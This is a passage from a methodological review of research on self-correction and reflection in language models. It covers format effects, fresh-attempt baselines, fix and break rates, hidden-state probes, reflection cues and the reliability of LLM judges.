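Suppose that a model answers 100 problems and runs out of tokens on 12 of them before stating an answer. On revision, it gives right answers to 10 of those 12, but two answers that were right at first are now missing. Among the problems with a readable answer both times, it fixes one and breaks one. Accuracy rises by 8 points, although correction contributed nothing. In general,

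$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} - \Delta_{\text{lost}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ covers problems with two readable answers, $\Delta_{\text{recovered}}$ is the share of problems where a missing answer became a right one, and $\Delta_{\text{lost}}$ is the share where a right answer went missing.

Chen, Qu and Wang applied this to 29 combinations of model and task, using models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. In 12 combinations, at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, and there the format effects were generally larger than the content effect. The format effects could even reverse the result for the same models and tasks. When the prompts often made models run out of tokens during the revision, revising seemed to do harm. With better prompts, most of the missing answers were in the first attempt, and revising seemed to help. The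 content effect was small in both cases.

A missing answer might still hide a real change in the model's conclusion. To check, the researchers kept the text of both attempts, added a phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):" and let the model write only a valid option or a number. Across 14 combinations, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the content effect. Some of the gap remained in the two combinations with the largest apparent gains. The forced answer is also newly generated, so it may not match what the model would have written on its own.

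Models with 0.8 or 2 billion parameters actually changed their answers, often for the worse. From 4 billion parameters up, the content effect was close to zero. Two much larger models showed no content effect on the five tasks completed, despite apparent gains of up to 27.5 points. However, four of those five tasks had too many unreadable answers to meet the study's own standard.

The same problem occurs inside a single trace, where Chen, Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's few late corrections were all of this kind.

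None of these experiments compares SFT with RL, but training can easily alter the format effects. If RL teaches a model to finish within the token limit, a second attempt has fewer missing answers to recover. Revision will then seem to help less, even if the model corrects its mistakes as well as before.

### Fixes that a fresh attempt would also make

Language models usually sample their answers at random, so a model that gets a problem wrong may get it right the next time without having learned anything from its mistake. The right baseline for a second attempt is therefore a fresh attempt by the same model at the same problem, without the first answer in its context.

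Suppose a model solves half of a test's problems 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 50%, and most of its wrong answers are on the harder half. If $p$ is the chance of solving a given problem, a fresh attempt fixes a wrong first answer with probability

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-p]} = \frac{0.16}{0.50} = 32\%.$$

A fix rate of 32% would therefore not be evidence of reflection. In this example, fresh attempts also replace 32% of the right answers with wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 50%.

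If someone tells the model which answers are wrong, however, it can keep the right ones and retry the others, which raises accuracy from 50% to 66% without any reflection. Oracle labels gave the same advantage in the early self-correction experiments.

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) gave eight models this advantage. The models had to invent four new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, or find four existing trick questions that were not already in it. Each question in the test has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The obvious price for the ball is 10 cents, but the right one is 5 cents. Three language models graded the results. For each rejected question, the model explained the failure, wrote itself some advice and tried again.

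The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. If every question had the same 23% chance of being valid, one fresh attempt at each rejected question would alone raise the total to about 41%. Calculated separately for each task, the expected share is 31% for invented questions, where the models reached 28%, and 49% for existing questions, where they reached 60%. These estimates are rough because some questions and sessions were harder than others.

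Weatherhead and colleagues also included a retry with no explanation or advice. It did as well as two of the three kinds of advice and somewhat worse than the third, a written explanation of the failure. Models marketed for reasoning didn't gain more than the others.

Of the 567 retries that failed, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as the original. But some faults, such as copying a known question, were so common that random failures would have matched 74.7% of the time, about 11 points less. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly wrote that a puzzle about lily pads was not part of the test and submitted it. On the retry, it gave the same reason and submitted the puzzle again.

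The researchers told the model that something was wrong, so this experiment tests whether it can use a diagnosis, not whether it can find an error. The grading was also imperfect. Its agreement with human graders had a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Without a fresh-attempt baseline, the numbers of fixes (wrong answers made right) and breaks (right answers made wrong) still give some evidence of whether reflection differs from trying again. When a model makes two independent attempts under the same conditions, a wrong answer followed by a right one is exactly as likely as the reverse, however hard the problem is, so fixes and breaks should be about equal in number. A large imbalance means that the second attempt did something a fresh attempt would not.

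The next table applies this check to two studies. Stav and colleagues asked current models to revise every answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small models with GRPO, then queried them a second time with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Both columns are shares of all attempts.

| Model and test | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
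|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, logic puzzles | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 with the cue | 15.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords with the cue | 6.5% | 6.0% |

Redrawing can't explain the results on the logic puzzles, where the models fixed many answers and broke almost none. On the expert-level questions and the crosswords, revision produced roughly the same balance of fixed and broken answers as redrawing would. A model could also reach that balance by fixing some answers for good reasons and breaking an equal number for bad reasons.

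An imbalance isn't proof of reflection either, because the second response may be longer or contain an answer that the first left out. A fresh attempt should therefore follow the original prompt and have as many tokens as the revision. It also needs some randomness in the sampling. Stav and colleagues always took the most likely token, which would make a fresh attempt reproduce the first answer.

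### Rechecking an answer that was never in doubt

A trace can read like a search for the answer even when the model's internal state already predicts what it will choose. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to predict the model's final answer to multiple-choice questions. Running a probe at each point in a trace shows how early the final choice becomes predictable.

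When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave the model's final choice a probability above 90% from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model began discussing Python 3, and both the probe's prediction and the written answer changed.

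In Boppana and colleagues' 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, reconsiderations were about twice as common when the probe was less certain. They made up 1.5% of the steps in the 215 traces where the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout, and 3.3% in the rest. These rates don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that events like these occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large changes in the probe's prediction.

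If reconsideration reflected a change in the model's state, the two should also happen close together. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after a large probe shift as at other times, but this did not hold on harder science questions. In gpt-oss-120b, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The results for both models depended heavily on the window size and on what counted as a shift.

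The probe predicts which answer the model will choose, and that answer may be wrong, so high confidence doesn't mean that a check was pointless. Easy questions also produce both high confidence and little need to reconsider. The evidence shows that reconsiderations are related to the model's internal state, but it can't show that writing them changes the answer.

### Testing whether reflection changes the outcome

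Comparing traces with and without reflection is the simplest approach, but the results are misleading. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro collected more than a million traces from models at many stages of GRPO training, and GPT-4o marked about 6% of them as switching to a different line of reasoning partway through. On MATH500, traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B with such a switch were right 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the others.

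Hard problems cause both shifts and wrong answers. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. Like the comparison of R1-Zero's responses, this one is still unfair to reflection, because a model may be more likely to change direction after a mistake. The data therefore don't support d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's conclusion that shifts are symptoms of instability rather than a means of correction.

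They also found that shifts didn't become more common or more helpful during training. But their RL runs were short and raised the small model's accuracy on MATH500 only from 31% to 35%, so these results are weak evidence about RL at a larger scale.

Researchers can avoid the problem by inserting reflection themselves, because they decide where it happens. The cue to reconsider raised the small model's accuracy on MATH500 from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains on problems where the model's next-token predictions had been less certain. However, all the cues were prompts to reconsider, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neutral instruction to continue would have worked as well.

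Kou and colleagues compared "Wait," with a neutral word, "Next,". They inserted either one or the other at 300 points where a step was correct and the model had carried on without revising it. After zero-RL, OLMo-3 revised the correct step 20.8% of the time when given "Wait," and 5.5% when given "Next,". In the base model, the rates were 11.7% and 5.0%. "Hold on," worked as well as "Wait,".

Kou and colleagues call this test inconclusive. If the figures were accurate, they would mean that RL made the word much better at triggering revision, even where nothing was wrong. But they come from a language model's labels, and in a sample checked against human labels, the model had caught only 27% of the real revisions. A program that looked for changed numbers found no difference between the two words, but only 5 of 50 changes it flagged were real.

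Removing markers has also given conflicting results. Kou and colleagues cite one study in which blocking these words lowered accuracy and another in which it did little harm to RL-trained models' performance. Even when a marker is blocked, the model can recheck its work in other words.

Chen, Wu and colleagues instead replaced whole steps, one at a time, in a model's reasoning on ten questions it had answered correctly. They put an incompatible step in place of the original and had the model write the rest again. A step counted as necessary if the answer then tended to be wrong. The average necessity was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose to 0.88 after they pruned the less necessary steps. This suggests that many steps in the original traces contributed little.

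Under this measure, better reflection lowers the scores of a model's other steps. A model that is good at catching mistakes will often detect the altered step and recover, so the original step will look unnecessary. Ten questions are also too few to compare training methods, and the published averages don't separate reflective steps from ordinary ones.

A cleaner design would take each trace up to the point where the model states an answer, then sample several continuations that recheck the answer and several that don't. Researchers could then compare the accuracy of the final answers. They would need to do this for both right and wrong initial answers, because rechecking may correct wrong answers but also lead the model to abandon right ones.

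### When the labels are wrong

Many of these tests rely on a language model to recognise reflection. Kou and colleagues checked two such judges against human labels on 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some from the base model and some from late in zero-RL. Ten trained annotators agreed on each label without knowing which model wrote the sentence. The table gives the estimated share of sentences that revise something.

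| Labelled by | Base model | Late in zero-RL | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.3% | 15.9% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

A researcher who used only the Qwen judge would conclude that RL had halved the rate of revision, whereas the human labels show a large increase. The two judges agree with people about equally often overall, but the location of the errors matters, and nearly all of the Qwen judge's false positives were in text from the base model. The human estimates are also imprecise because there are so few sentences, and the confidence interval for the later model runs from 4.4% to 36.0%.

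High overall agreement can hide poor agreement on the behaviour of interest. The automatic labels that Chen, Wu and colleagues used for 17 kinds of reasoning step had a kappa of 0.81 overall, but only 0.59 when every kind counted equally. Agreement was weakest on rare kinds, including some of the deeper forms of reflection.

A judge, like the phrase search in the multiplication experiment, may detect an SFT model's stock phrases more easily than an RL model's silent corrections, so it can be accurate on average and still bias a comparison towards one training method. GPT-4o's labels in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study agreed well with human ones, with a kappa of 0.79, but their procedure recorded no shift whenever a trace lacked certain cue words.

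### What a fair comparison needs to measure

A fair comparison would train SFT and RL models from the same checkpoint, on the same problems, with a similar number of sampled responses and several runs of each method. It would also need at least the following measurements for every model.

- First-answer accuracy, fix rate and break rate, with the underlying counts. Problems with a missing answer in either attempt need a separate count.
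- The same rates for fresh attempts, using the same sampling settings and as many tokens as the revision used.
- How often the model rejects wrong answers and right ones, both its own and a shared set that every model sees. The shared set shows whether one model judges better when the mistakes are the same, and each model's own answers show whether it can judge the mistakes it actually makes.
- The effect of reflection on the final answer, from continuations that branch after right and wrong answers.
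- Human labels for a sample from each model, made without knowledge of the training method. Researchers should report a judge's errors separately for the SFT and RL models.

The tests also need to be large enough. Researchers would need about 1,700 wrong first answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the fix rates of SCoRe (14.5%) and Pair-SFT (11.3%) at the usual 5% significance level. At the accuracies in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, this means roughly 4,000 test problems instead of 500.
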